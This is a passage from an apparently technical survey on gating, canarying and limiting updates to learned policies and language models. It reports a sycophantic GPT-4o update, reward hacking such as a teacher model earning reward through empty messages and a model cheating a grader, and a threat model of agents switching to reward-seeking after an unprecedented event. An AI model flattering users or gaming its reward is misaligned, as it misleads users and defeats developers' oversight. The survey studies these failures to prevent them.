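In six recorded series of rounds in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert decided every round without a wrong verdict, after collecting an average of 19.4 percent of the possible scores. This version also used scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones. A poor prediction makes the trial longer but does not weaken the guarantee, because the method fixes its predictions before drawing the random order. The guarantee applies only to the chosen tasks, although in these experiments the accepted edits also raised accuracy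 on fresh tasks.

### Departing from the baseline only where the data suffice

The gates described so far accept or reject a whole policy. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), mentioned earlier, works on individual actions, keeping the baseline's probability for any action with too few examples in a given situation. The operator sets the number of examples required, N, and the new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those with enough examples (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*).

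Suppose that for soft bags the baseline grips the middle 50 percent of the time, the edge 30 percent and the corner 20 percent. The log covers 100 soft bags, with 50 middle grips, 30 edge grips and 20 corner grips, and N is 25. The corner has fewer than N examples, so the new policy still grips it 20 percent of the time, however good or bad those 20 results look. If the edge has a better record than the middle, the new policy grips the edge the other 80 percent of the time.

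If N is large enough, the new policy's value is very likely to be no more than a chosen amount ζ below the baseline's, but the theory requires a very large N. In a problem with 100 situations, 4 actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, where each step's reward counts 10 percent less than the previous step's, the largest possible total is 10. For 95 percent confidence that the loss is at most 1, Engelen and colleagues' formula gives an N of up to 5.5 million examples of each action in each situation. In practice, researchers usually choose N by hand and then calculate how large a loss the theory allows.

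Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by pooling examples that share a cause. For instance, if a worn suction cup slips equally often on boxes and envelopes, both kinds of package provide evidence about the same probability. In their tests, pooling and methods for ruling out actions that the best policy would never take together cut the data requirement by several orders of magnitude. But the operator has to know in advance which probabilities are equal.

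SPIBB is also safe only relative to its baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method assumes a safe baseline and doesn't limit how often the new policy enters a dangerous state. They add a *shield*, which uses the log to estimate each action's worst plausible risk and blocks actions whose risk is above a limit. On four standard problems, the shielded version usually had better average and worst-case results, especially with little data. The shield needs a list of the dangerous states, so it does not protect against unforeseen dangers.

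Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement instead of a count to decide where to keep the baseline. Their algorithm, for choices between two actions such as treating a patient or not, finds the policy that did best on part of the data and others that did nearly as well. It abstains in cases where they disagree, and the baseline decides those cases. The resulting policy then faces a test on separate data, and replaces the baseline only if

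estimated gain − z × (standard deviation) / √n > 0

The algorithm tries several versions that differ in how readily they abstain, so it applies a Bonferroni correction. With five versions and δ = 0.05, z rises from 1.64 to 2.33, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed. Schweisthal and colleagues likewise widen their bounds because they compare several values of N, the number of answers drawn from a language model.

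In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the abstaining method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 or more cases, it also found improvements more often than the methods of Thomas and colleagues, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer cases, a simpler method that tests only the best-looking policy did better. The synthetic data met the method's assumptions by design, including that both actions have a reasonable chance of being chosen in every case and that no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome. Hospital records may contain such hidden factors.

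### Promoting stock-ordering rules on past demand

In some problems, a log can show what an untried policy would have done. A shop's orders to its suppliers have little effect on what its customers want, so any ordering rule can be tested against a record of past demand. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to promote ordering rules that a language model writes as short programs.

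The system replays each new rule on past demand and compares its cost with that of a trusted reference rule and of the best rule found so far, the "champion". The new rule becomes champion if

lower bound on its saving over the reference ≥ ξ

lower bound on its saving over the champion ≥ ε + ξ

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth having, and ξ is an allowance for the difference between past and future demand. At the end of the search, the system uses the rule with the highest optimistic estimate among those that meet the first condition. If none meets it, the system keeps the reference rule.

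Huang and colleagues tested the system on 30 synthetic products and 30 from real shops, comparing its costs over the following 30 days with those of the best of five standard ordering rules. The system's rule was cheaper for 25 of the synthetic products, by an average of 15.9 percent, and for 20 of the real ones, by an average of 9.2 percent. Two deep-learning methods beat the best standard rule for 11 and 16 of the real products. The researchers had to estimate some of the demand for the real products, because sales records don't include what customers would have bought when a shop was out of stock.

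These results show that the promoted rules often saved money, but they do not test the theoretical guarantee that the gate keeps its error below δ. The standard version of the gate uses Hoeffding's inequality and corrects for every comparison in the search, which can mean 125 if the model proposes 60 rules. Even with 100 independent replays, the margin would be about 41 percent of the largest possible saving, and few rules could pass. The experiments had only 100 or 365 days of history per product, so Huang and colleagues used a margin adjusted for small samples instead. They also estimated ξ from data.

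### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Every guarantee here covers only the quantity the gate measures, usually an average. If scores run from 0 to 1, a fault in one pick in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001, and a gain of 0.02 elsewhere would be at least 200 times larger. A gate that has to protect against such a fault needs a separate limit on the fault's rate, which requires much larger trials under the rule of three.

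The sample sizes also assume independent cases. Packages from the same truck tend to resemble one another, so 100 picks from one truck contain less information than 100 picks from different trucks. If the results within a truckload of 100 have a correlation of 0.1, each case is worth about a tenth of an independent one, and the Hoeffding example needs about 41,000 cases instead of 3,750. Repeating a simulation of the same few scenes has a similar effect, because it adds many runs but little variety.

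The environment must also stay the same between the trial and later use. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Huang and colleagues' allowance ξ permits a limited change, but someone has to set the limit. A warehouse could estimate it from how much its packages changed in past years, but the estimate would be too small if a large new customer shipped everything in soft bags.

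## Giving a new version a small share of real cases

A canary release gives the candidate version a small share of real cases, which is the surest way to test it on cases that resemble the system's daily work. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds sooner than people.

### How a canary release works

A typical canary release has four steps:

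1. The operator chooses a share, such as 1 percent, and decides what to measure and which results would stop the trial.
2. Software assigns cases at random to the candidate or the baseline, preferably keeping each user or conversation with one version.
3. The operator compares the candidate's results with those of a control group that the baseline handles over the same period.
4. If the candidate looks no worse, the operator widens its share, perhaps to 10 percent and then to half. Otherwise the operator rolls back.

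The control group has to run at the same time as the new version because demand changes from day to day. If a company replaces the whole system on a Monday and compares Monday's results with Sunday's, it is comparing a working day with a weekend.

The operator also has to keep separate figures for the two groups. In an example from Google's chapter on canary releases, a candidate with 5 percent of the traffic fails on 20 percent of its requests. The error rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which could be mistaken for ordinary errors, but the candidate's own figures clearly show the fault.

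Google recommends watching at most a dozen measurements. The first and smallest stage should use the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and later stages can use subtler ones that need more data.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automates the comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system runs a set of checks and fails the candidate if any one of them fails. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, so a candidate can pass while both groups are doing badly. It also learns which anomalies are normal for a service and ignores them, so an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can train the system to accept it.

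### A different question from an A/B test

An *A/B test* also splits users at random between two versions, and Google calls canarying effectively the same process. But teams use an A/B test to find out which version is better, for instance at getting customers to complete a purchase, and a canary release to find out whether the new version has broken something. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises against mixing the two. An A/B test can take days to reach statistical significance, whereas operators want a canary to finish in minutes or hours.

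Passing a short canary is weak evidence that a candidate is good. Google's system can pass or fail a candidate on five minutes of data, and many of its checks fail a candidate only if it is significantly worse than the control.

CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a gate that partly makes up for this. It collects data over a longer period before promoting a new version, but rolls back soon after a check starts to fail. Frequent checking raises the risk of false alarms unless the operator uses a sequential test.

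### How exposure limits detection

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and a new version has a fault that adds one failure per 10,000 requests. With 1 percent of the traffic, the new version handles 10,000 requests and causes about one extra failure an hour. After a full release, it would cause about 100 an hour.

One extra failure an hour is hard to notice if the old version also fails sometimes. If the old version fails on 10 requests in 10,000, the canary group will have about 10 failures an hour without the fault and 11 with it. The hourly count can vary from about 4 to 16 by chance alone. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need about 65 hours of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fault.

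With 10 percent of the traffic, the same test would need only about 7 hours. At either share, the fault causes 65 to 70 extra failures before the test is likely to detect it, so the smaller share delays detection without much reducing the harm from this fault. The smaller share helps more with much worse faults. These show up almost at once, and the harm they do before staff can react is proportional to the share.

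The choice of measurement can matter more than the share. If the fault causes a kind of failure that the old version never produces, one case is enough to reveal it, and with a 1 percent share that case arrives in about an hour on average.

The time available also limits what a canary can detect. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team that follows this advice and releases every day can't run each canary for 65 hours, so it has to accept that some small faults will get through.

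Recent guides to AI agents use similar shares. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1 to 5 percent of traffic while monitoring user satisfaction, errors and how often a conversation goes to a human. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed *prompt*, the written instructions for a language model, 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. The strength of this test depends on the service's traffic. At 1,000 requests an hour, a 10 percent share yields 4,800 cases in 48 hours. Even if none of them failed, the rule of three would only rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,600.

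### A flattering model that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release didn't stop the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

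Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and the ratings had also been part of the training reward. Because the test partly measured what training had increased, adding users would have made the same wrong result look more certain.

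OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned to add a trial for some releases with volunteers who give direct feedback. These changes address the failure better than a longer rollout would have, but they depend on testers recognising the next problem and on managers listening to them.

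### Faults that looked like normal variation

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the models; the models themselves had not changed.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong place, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent. The share of affected requests had grown about twentyfold without passing a gate, because nobody knew about the fault.

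The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had masked the bug, but engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

After benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, Anthropic normally deploys changes to small "canary" groups first. It does not say how these changes performed in the canary groups, but its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a test that scores only the final answer can miss. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms,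 so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Even a good test would have missed the first fault if it averaged results over all requests. Suppose the right servers give a bad answer 5 percent of the time and the wrong ones 10 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5 to 5.04 percent. Some users were affected much more than others, because someone whose request reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

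Anthropic rolled back or fixed all three faults in September. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, where a routing error can show up. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A healthy system almost never produces these characters, so the check can detect a fault from few cases.

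### A file that skipped the stages

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a program. The model depends on a file that lists its *features*, the properties of a request that it uses as inputs. On 18 November 2025, this file brought down much of Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database's access rules. A query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software on Cloudflare's servers could accept at most 200, and crashed. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that block bots may have turned away real people.

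The first customers saw errors at 11:28. Engineers restored an old copy of the file at 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06.

The database change was reaching the database machines in stages. But every five minutes one of those machines built a new feature file, which went to the whole network. Machines with the change built bad files and the others built good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Because the change was gradual, only some of the files were bad, but each bad file still reached every server. A canary for the feature file would have sent each new version to a few servers first.

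Cloudflare already had such a process for software. New versions go to employees first, then to free customers, and then to growing shares of the remaining customers, with automatic rollback. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied this process to configuration changes, which reached the network within seconds so that it could react quickly when attackers changed their methods. On 5 December another instant configuration change cut off 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

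By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and rolls them back automatically. The servers now also keep using the old file if they can't read a new one. The company says this work would have prevented both outages.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval rules among the things a release may have to control. Changing any of them can alter what an agent does, so a company that runs canaries only for new models releases the other changes without that test.

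### Harms outside the comparison

A canary runs for a limited time on a limited group of people, so it can miss some harms. *AI Feature Soak Windows* (2026), an engineer's blog post, gives the example of a prompt change that raised a test score by 3 percent but made answers about 200 tokens (word fragments) longer. The extra cost did not show on the first day, but by the fourth week, when traffic had tripled, it had reached five figures a month. The team could have caught this early by measuring answer length. Emotional reliance on a chatbot, one of the concerns OpenAI raised about its sycophantic update, may take weeks to develop, so a short canary could miss it whatever the operator measures. Keeping a small random group on the old version for months after a release would help detect such slow harms, although by then people may have adapted to the new model.

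Other harms affect people who are not in the trial. If a flattering model tells someone they are right in a family quarrel, that person may give it a thumbs-up, but nobody records what the relative thinks. If a faster grasp cracks the contents of a package, the warehouse's figures don't show the damage, because the customer discovers it days later.

A canary can miss a fault that affects few users. Suppose a service has a million users, and a fault affects one in 10,000. A 1 percent canary has 10,000 users, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is affected. The canary's users are also often not chosen at random. If they are mostly employees and free customers, for instance, they may never use a feature that large businesses depend on.

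Rare circumstances cause the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change of 26 March 2026 that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn too, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

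That was one of three changes that lowered Claude Code's quality that spring. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now plans a broader set of tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a wait to let slower problems appear.

The comparison can also mislead if the two groups affect each other. Suppose two warehouse arms share a conveyor belt, and the one with the new grasp takes the easy boxes and leaves the soft bags. The other arm's record gets worse, so the new grasp looks better than it is. Google points out that in software, an answer from the canary can change a user's next request, which may go to the control. A bad canary can also slow down a database that both groups use, making both worse while the difference between them stays small. Google therefore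 recommends checking absolute standards as well. Davidovič and Beyer suggest comparing the parts that serve the canary with separate parts that serve the control, which works only if the operator can separate them.

### What rollback restores

Rollback limits harm only if it is quick. An operator can make it quick by keeping the old version running and redirecting traffic to it, but Google notes that this takes twice the resources. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose operators kept the previous system available while they moved the new one from replayed requests to a small canary and then expanded it by region and language. They log the assistant's parts separately, so they can roll back only the faulty one.

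The people who have to act also need access. During Cloudflare's outage, security systems blocked staff from using some of the tools they needed, and many customers could not log in to change their settings. The company has since set up backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill in April 2026.

For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic rollback after signs such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that somebody must have explicit authority to stop the trial, and that the candidate must not change itself while the trial runs. If it did, the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

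Even an instant rollback restores only the software. It doesn't undo the emails an agent has sent or the payments it has made, and other systems may already have acted on them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore accepts a simple split of traffic for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. When an agent's tools have serious consequences, it also requires controls on transactions, such as holding a payment until someone confirms it, and planned compensating actions, such as a refund. A canary can limit what the candidate may do as well as how many cases it gets. For example, a new version might draft payments for 5 percent of customers but have no permission to send them. That protects the customers' money, but the trial provides no evidence about what happens when the agent sends payments itself.

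## Limiting how far one update can move behaviour

A canary release keeps most users on the old version until there is evidence about the new one. A reinforcement learner may change its policy thousands of times during training, too often to test each change separately. It can instead adopt each change immediately and keep each one small.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford called their version *conservative policy iteration*. It repeats three steps:

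1. Run the current policy and estimate each action's *advantage*. This is the extra total reward from taking that action once and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout.
2. Find a "greedy" policy that usually picks actions with a high advantage.
3. Mix a small share α of the greedy policy into the current one. This α is the λ of the probation formula.

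Switching completely to the greedy policy (λ = 1) risks the sharp fall in performance described earlier. Learners usually *discount* later rewards, counting each step's reward γ times as much as the previous step's. With γ = 0.99, a learner looks ahead roughly 100 steps. If its value estimates are off by up to 1 percent of the possible range, the theoretical limit on the loss from a full switch is almost twice that range, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

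Small steps do have a guarantee. Let R be the largest reward for one step and A the greedy policy's average advantage in the situations the current policy reaches, with both values and advantages expressed as average reward per step. Kakade and Langford showed that

α = (1 − γ) · A / 4R guarantees a gain of at least A² / 8R

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.01, α is 1 in 40,000 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0000125. The real gain may be much larger, but a learner that relied on the guarantee alone would improve very slowly.

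Kakade and Langford also assumed that the learner can restart from a wide range of situations, so that it learns about ones the current policy seldom reaches. This is easy in a simulator, but in a warehouse someone would have to rebuild the pile of packages each time.

### Why the estimate holds only near the old policy

The new policy's total reward equals the old policy's plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, added up over the situations that the new policy reaches. The learner doesn't know those situations yet, because its data come from the old policy. It therefore adds up the advantages over the situations the old policy reached. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error for any two policies, not just mixtures:

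η(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

- η is a policy's true performance, meaning its average total discounted reward.
- L is the estimate of that performance from the old policy's situations.
- ε is the size of the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action in any situation.
- γ is the discount.
- α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. For a mixture, it is at most the share of the new policy.

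The proof shows why α is squared. Two policies at distance α can share their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability 1 − α. When they first disagree, the new policy is still in a situation the old one would have reached, so the estimate is correct for its action. After that, the situations may differ: the arm's first new grasp starts from a pile the old policy left, but its second may start from a pile the first grasp disturbed. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, and the chance of two is roughly proportional to α².

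The factor (1 − γ)² makes long tasks expensive. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty is 39,600 · α². Keeping it below 0.1 requires

α < √(0.1 / 39,600) ≈ 0.0016

In any situation, the new policy may then depart from the old one about once in 630 choices.

Even this assumes accurate advantages. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that the classic guarantees cover learners that keep separate values for each situation, or nearly so. Most current systems use neural networks, where a change for one situation also affects others. The paper proposes variants that restore the guarantees for such learners.

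### Looser limits in practice

Practical methods allow much larger steps. Many of them measure the step with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average evidence that an action drawn from P provides for P over Q. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if P sometimes takes an action that Q never takes. KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) usually differ.

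Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) maximizes the estimate L, subject to a limit on the average of KL(old ‖ new). Schulman and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 for their simulated robots. Under that limit, an arm that lifts from above in 80 percent of attempts could drop to about 74 percent in one update. That is a total variation distance of 0.06, which gives a penalty of about 143 in the example above. No policy could lose more than 100 in that example, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

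TRPO also replaces the largest divergence in any situation with an average over situations. If soft bags make up one pick in 1,000 and the arm's behaviour changes only on them, a limit of 0.01 on the average permits a divergence of 10 on soft bags. The arm could go from always using a particular grip on soft bags to using it on one in 22,000 of them. The theory behind TRPO does not account for errors in the estimated advantages.

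The method still learned swimming, hopping and walking in simulation, while a related method with a fixed penalty instead of the limit never learned to hop or walk forwards. Pole-balancing was the one task where the researchers could enforce the stricter limit on the largest divergence, and the method learned only somewhat more slowly under that limit.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is simpler. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of each action taken, and maximised the average of

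min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

Here A is that action's estimated advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the arm lifts from the side 20 percent of the time and this turns out well. The objective increases as that probability rises to 24 percent, then stays flat. If the probability falls instead, taking the minimum leaves the penalty unclipped, so training still pushes the probability back up.

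The researchers compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and 0.74 with the best KL penalty. Removing the limit made a much larger difference than changing its type. The average fell to −0.39, because on one task the learner ended up far worse than random.

Clipping removes the incentive to change the policy too much, but the policy can still change too much because an update meant for one action can shift the probability of another that depends on the same weights. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) adds that bounded ratios would at least bound the total variation distance, which the guarantee depends on. But ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 still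 allow a distance of 0.1, for which the penalty in the same example would be 396.

The classic bound fails for language models because each token counts as an action and training usually doesn't discount later tokens. With γ = 1 the penalty is infinite, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version based on the answer's length, T. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that bounds growing with T² are useless for long answers, and gets a meaningful guarantee by limiting the change in whole answers. Limiting each token separately is much looser. If each token in a 38-token answer becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 1,000 times as likely.

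The position of a change matters too, because an early token influences all the tokens after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets tighter limits at the start of an answer and keeps a running budget for the total change.

### Small steps with a learned model of the world

A learner that plans with its own model of the world also has to stay close to its old policy, because that is where the model has data. *Deep SPI*, by Delgrange and colleagues, requires the ratio of new to old probability to stay between 2 − C and C for every action in every situation, with C between 1 and 2. Repeated updates within this range never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best one, provided that the advantages are exact, the number of situations is finite and the learner samples all of them.

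When the learner evaluates the new policy inside its model, the limit is much tighter. The gap between predicted and real performance is at most the model's average error on the old policy's data, times the average length of a run, times

1 / (1/D − γ)

where D is the largest ratio. (The model's error here includes a factor for how sharply its predictions change between similar situations.) D has to stay below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. A side grip with a probability of 20 percent could rise only to about 20.2 percent in one update. The multiplier is 100 when D = 1, about 200 when D = 1.005, and grows without limit as D approaches 1/γ.

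Delgrange and colleagues also address the problem that a network may learn to treat two situations as the same because the old policy does equally well in both. A new action that is excellent in one and disastrous in the other then looks either good on average or so bad that the network never uses it. They built a small maze with two corridors whose last cells differ in this way. PPO treated the two cells as the same and scored about 4.8, while their algorithm, DeepSPI, distinguished them and scored about 8.

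On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO, and higher than PPO with a similar world model but no limit on how learning the model could shift the policy. However, DeepSPI uses PPO-style clipping because enforcing the ratio strictly is much harder, so the proofs do not fully cover the program tested. Another version trained its policy entirely on imagined runs, a use of the model that the tight limit is meant to make safe. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods.

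### Setting the limit from the safe policy's data

An operator seldom knows what KL divergence is acceptable but may know what rate of harm is. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, convert a tolerated rate of harm into a limit on change. Their method needs a safe policy whose average harm is already within the tolerance, and a new policy that may come from any kind of training:

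1. Log the safe policy's actions and the harm each one caused, and set part of this log aside for calibration.
2. For a given limit β, cap each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Reweight the calibration cases to estimate the harm this capped policy would cause. Add an allowance that treats the next, unseen case as the worst possible.
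4. Start with the smallest β and raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Use the last β that passed.
5. Draw actions from the safe or the new policy, and accept or reject each one at random so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy.

In the earlier example with two grips, the safe policy lifts from the side 20 percent of the time and the new one 60 percent. At β = 0.5 the capped policy is identical to the safe one. At β = 2 it lifts from the side half the time, and at β = 3 it is identical to the new policy.

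The direction of the search matters. An operator who tested every β and took the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose harm the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues require every smaller β to pass as well, and prove that

expected harm ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) · s

Here τ is the tolerance, B is the greatest harm one action can do, and s is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case is replaced by another. With τ = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.208. The proof uses exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate, so the experiments used approximations.

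One experiment let a learner choose its own training examples from three data sets, with a made-up rule marking some as forbidden. The method kept violations at the target of 20 percent while the learner's predictions improved. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem modelled on designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals became invalid. With tolerances above 60 percent, the controlled model slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

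A related method from the same paper filtered false claims out of a language model's medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as competing methods did. But it adjusts a filter, not the policy. In the experiments on policies, a violation did little more harm than wasting an attempt, so those experiments show that the calibration works but provide little evidence about rare, serious harm.

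Like the earlier guarantees, this one covers only the average over all cases and assumes that the mix of cases stays the same.

### Closeness to a model that only predicts

TRPO and PPO limit how far each update can move the policy from the previous one, but they don't limit the total change over many updates. Developers of language models often add a penalty on KL(new ‖ original), which discourages the model from moving far from a fixed starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, and notes that some recent developers leave the penalty out.

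Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this penalty may not restrain a capable agent. The starting point is usually a model trained to predict human text, which only approximates the people who wrote it. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the model gives it a small probability because its data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

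The argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions that people would never take.
2. An agent trained for reward can seek out those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple to describe, for instance "do whatever raises the reward".
4. A good predictor favours simple explanations, so it gives simple behaviour more probability than it deserves.

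Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. One of these programs describes people who behave normally until some unprecedented event and pursue the reward from then on. Until the event happens, no data can count against this program. If it is 20 bits longer than the program for normal behaviour, it keeps about a millionth of that program's weight. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to pursuing the reward, and this adds only about 14 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) to its total divergence from the predictor, however long it continues.

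More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened. How dangerous the result would be depends on whether near-maximal reward requires harmful acts and whether the agent is capable enough to find them.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. A second copy of Mixtral played the student, and the teacher earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

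The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. The classifier rated these as neutral, which reliably earned half of the maximum. The teacher spent most of its budget in the first few turns, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used almost none of the rest. With a budget of 20 nats, it also changed its line spacing to fit in more empty turns. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 89 percent of pairs.

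In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same or rose, even though the divergence per token fell. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has stayed normal.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing an agent exploiting the probability that a predictor gives to simple behaviour people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward is simple to pursue, since silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded. The budgets were also large. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations, and with 20 nats, it can always do something the model does once in 485 million.

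### Possible replies

Tightening the limit also blocks useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on tasks with a grader it could cheat, and without a limit the model cheated in up to 49.8 percent of cases. A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

Another measure of distance might work better, but total variation does worse, according to Cohen and colleagues. Under that limit, the only actions an agent makes more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if its starting point is perfectly trustworthy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises changes both in the situations the system reaches and in what it does there. That would catch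 a small change in action that leads to a new situation, but it still relies on a trustworthy baseline.

Developers can also fix the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains it to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. Removing the KL penalty made results much worse with an ordinary learned reward model, but better with the pessimistic one. Without the penalty, training relies on the reward model not to overrate any kind of answer the language model might find.

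Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help, which it does less often over time. If the true model is in the set, the predictor never overestimates how likely the people are to take an action, so an agent kept close to the predictor also stays close to the people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this predictor for a large language model.

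### Small changes that permit one catastrophic act

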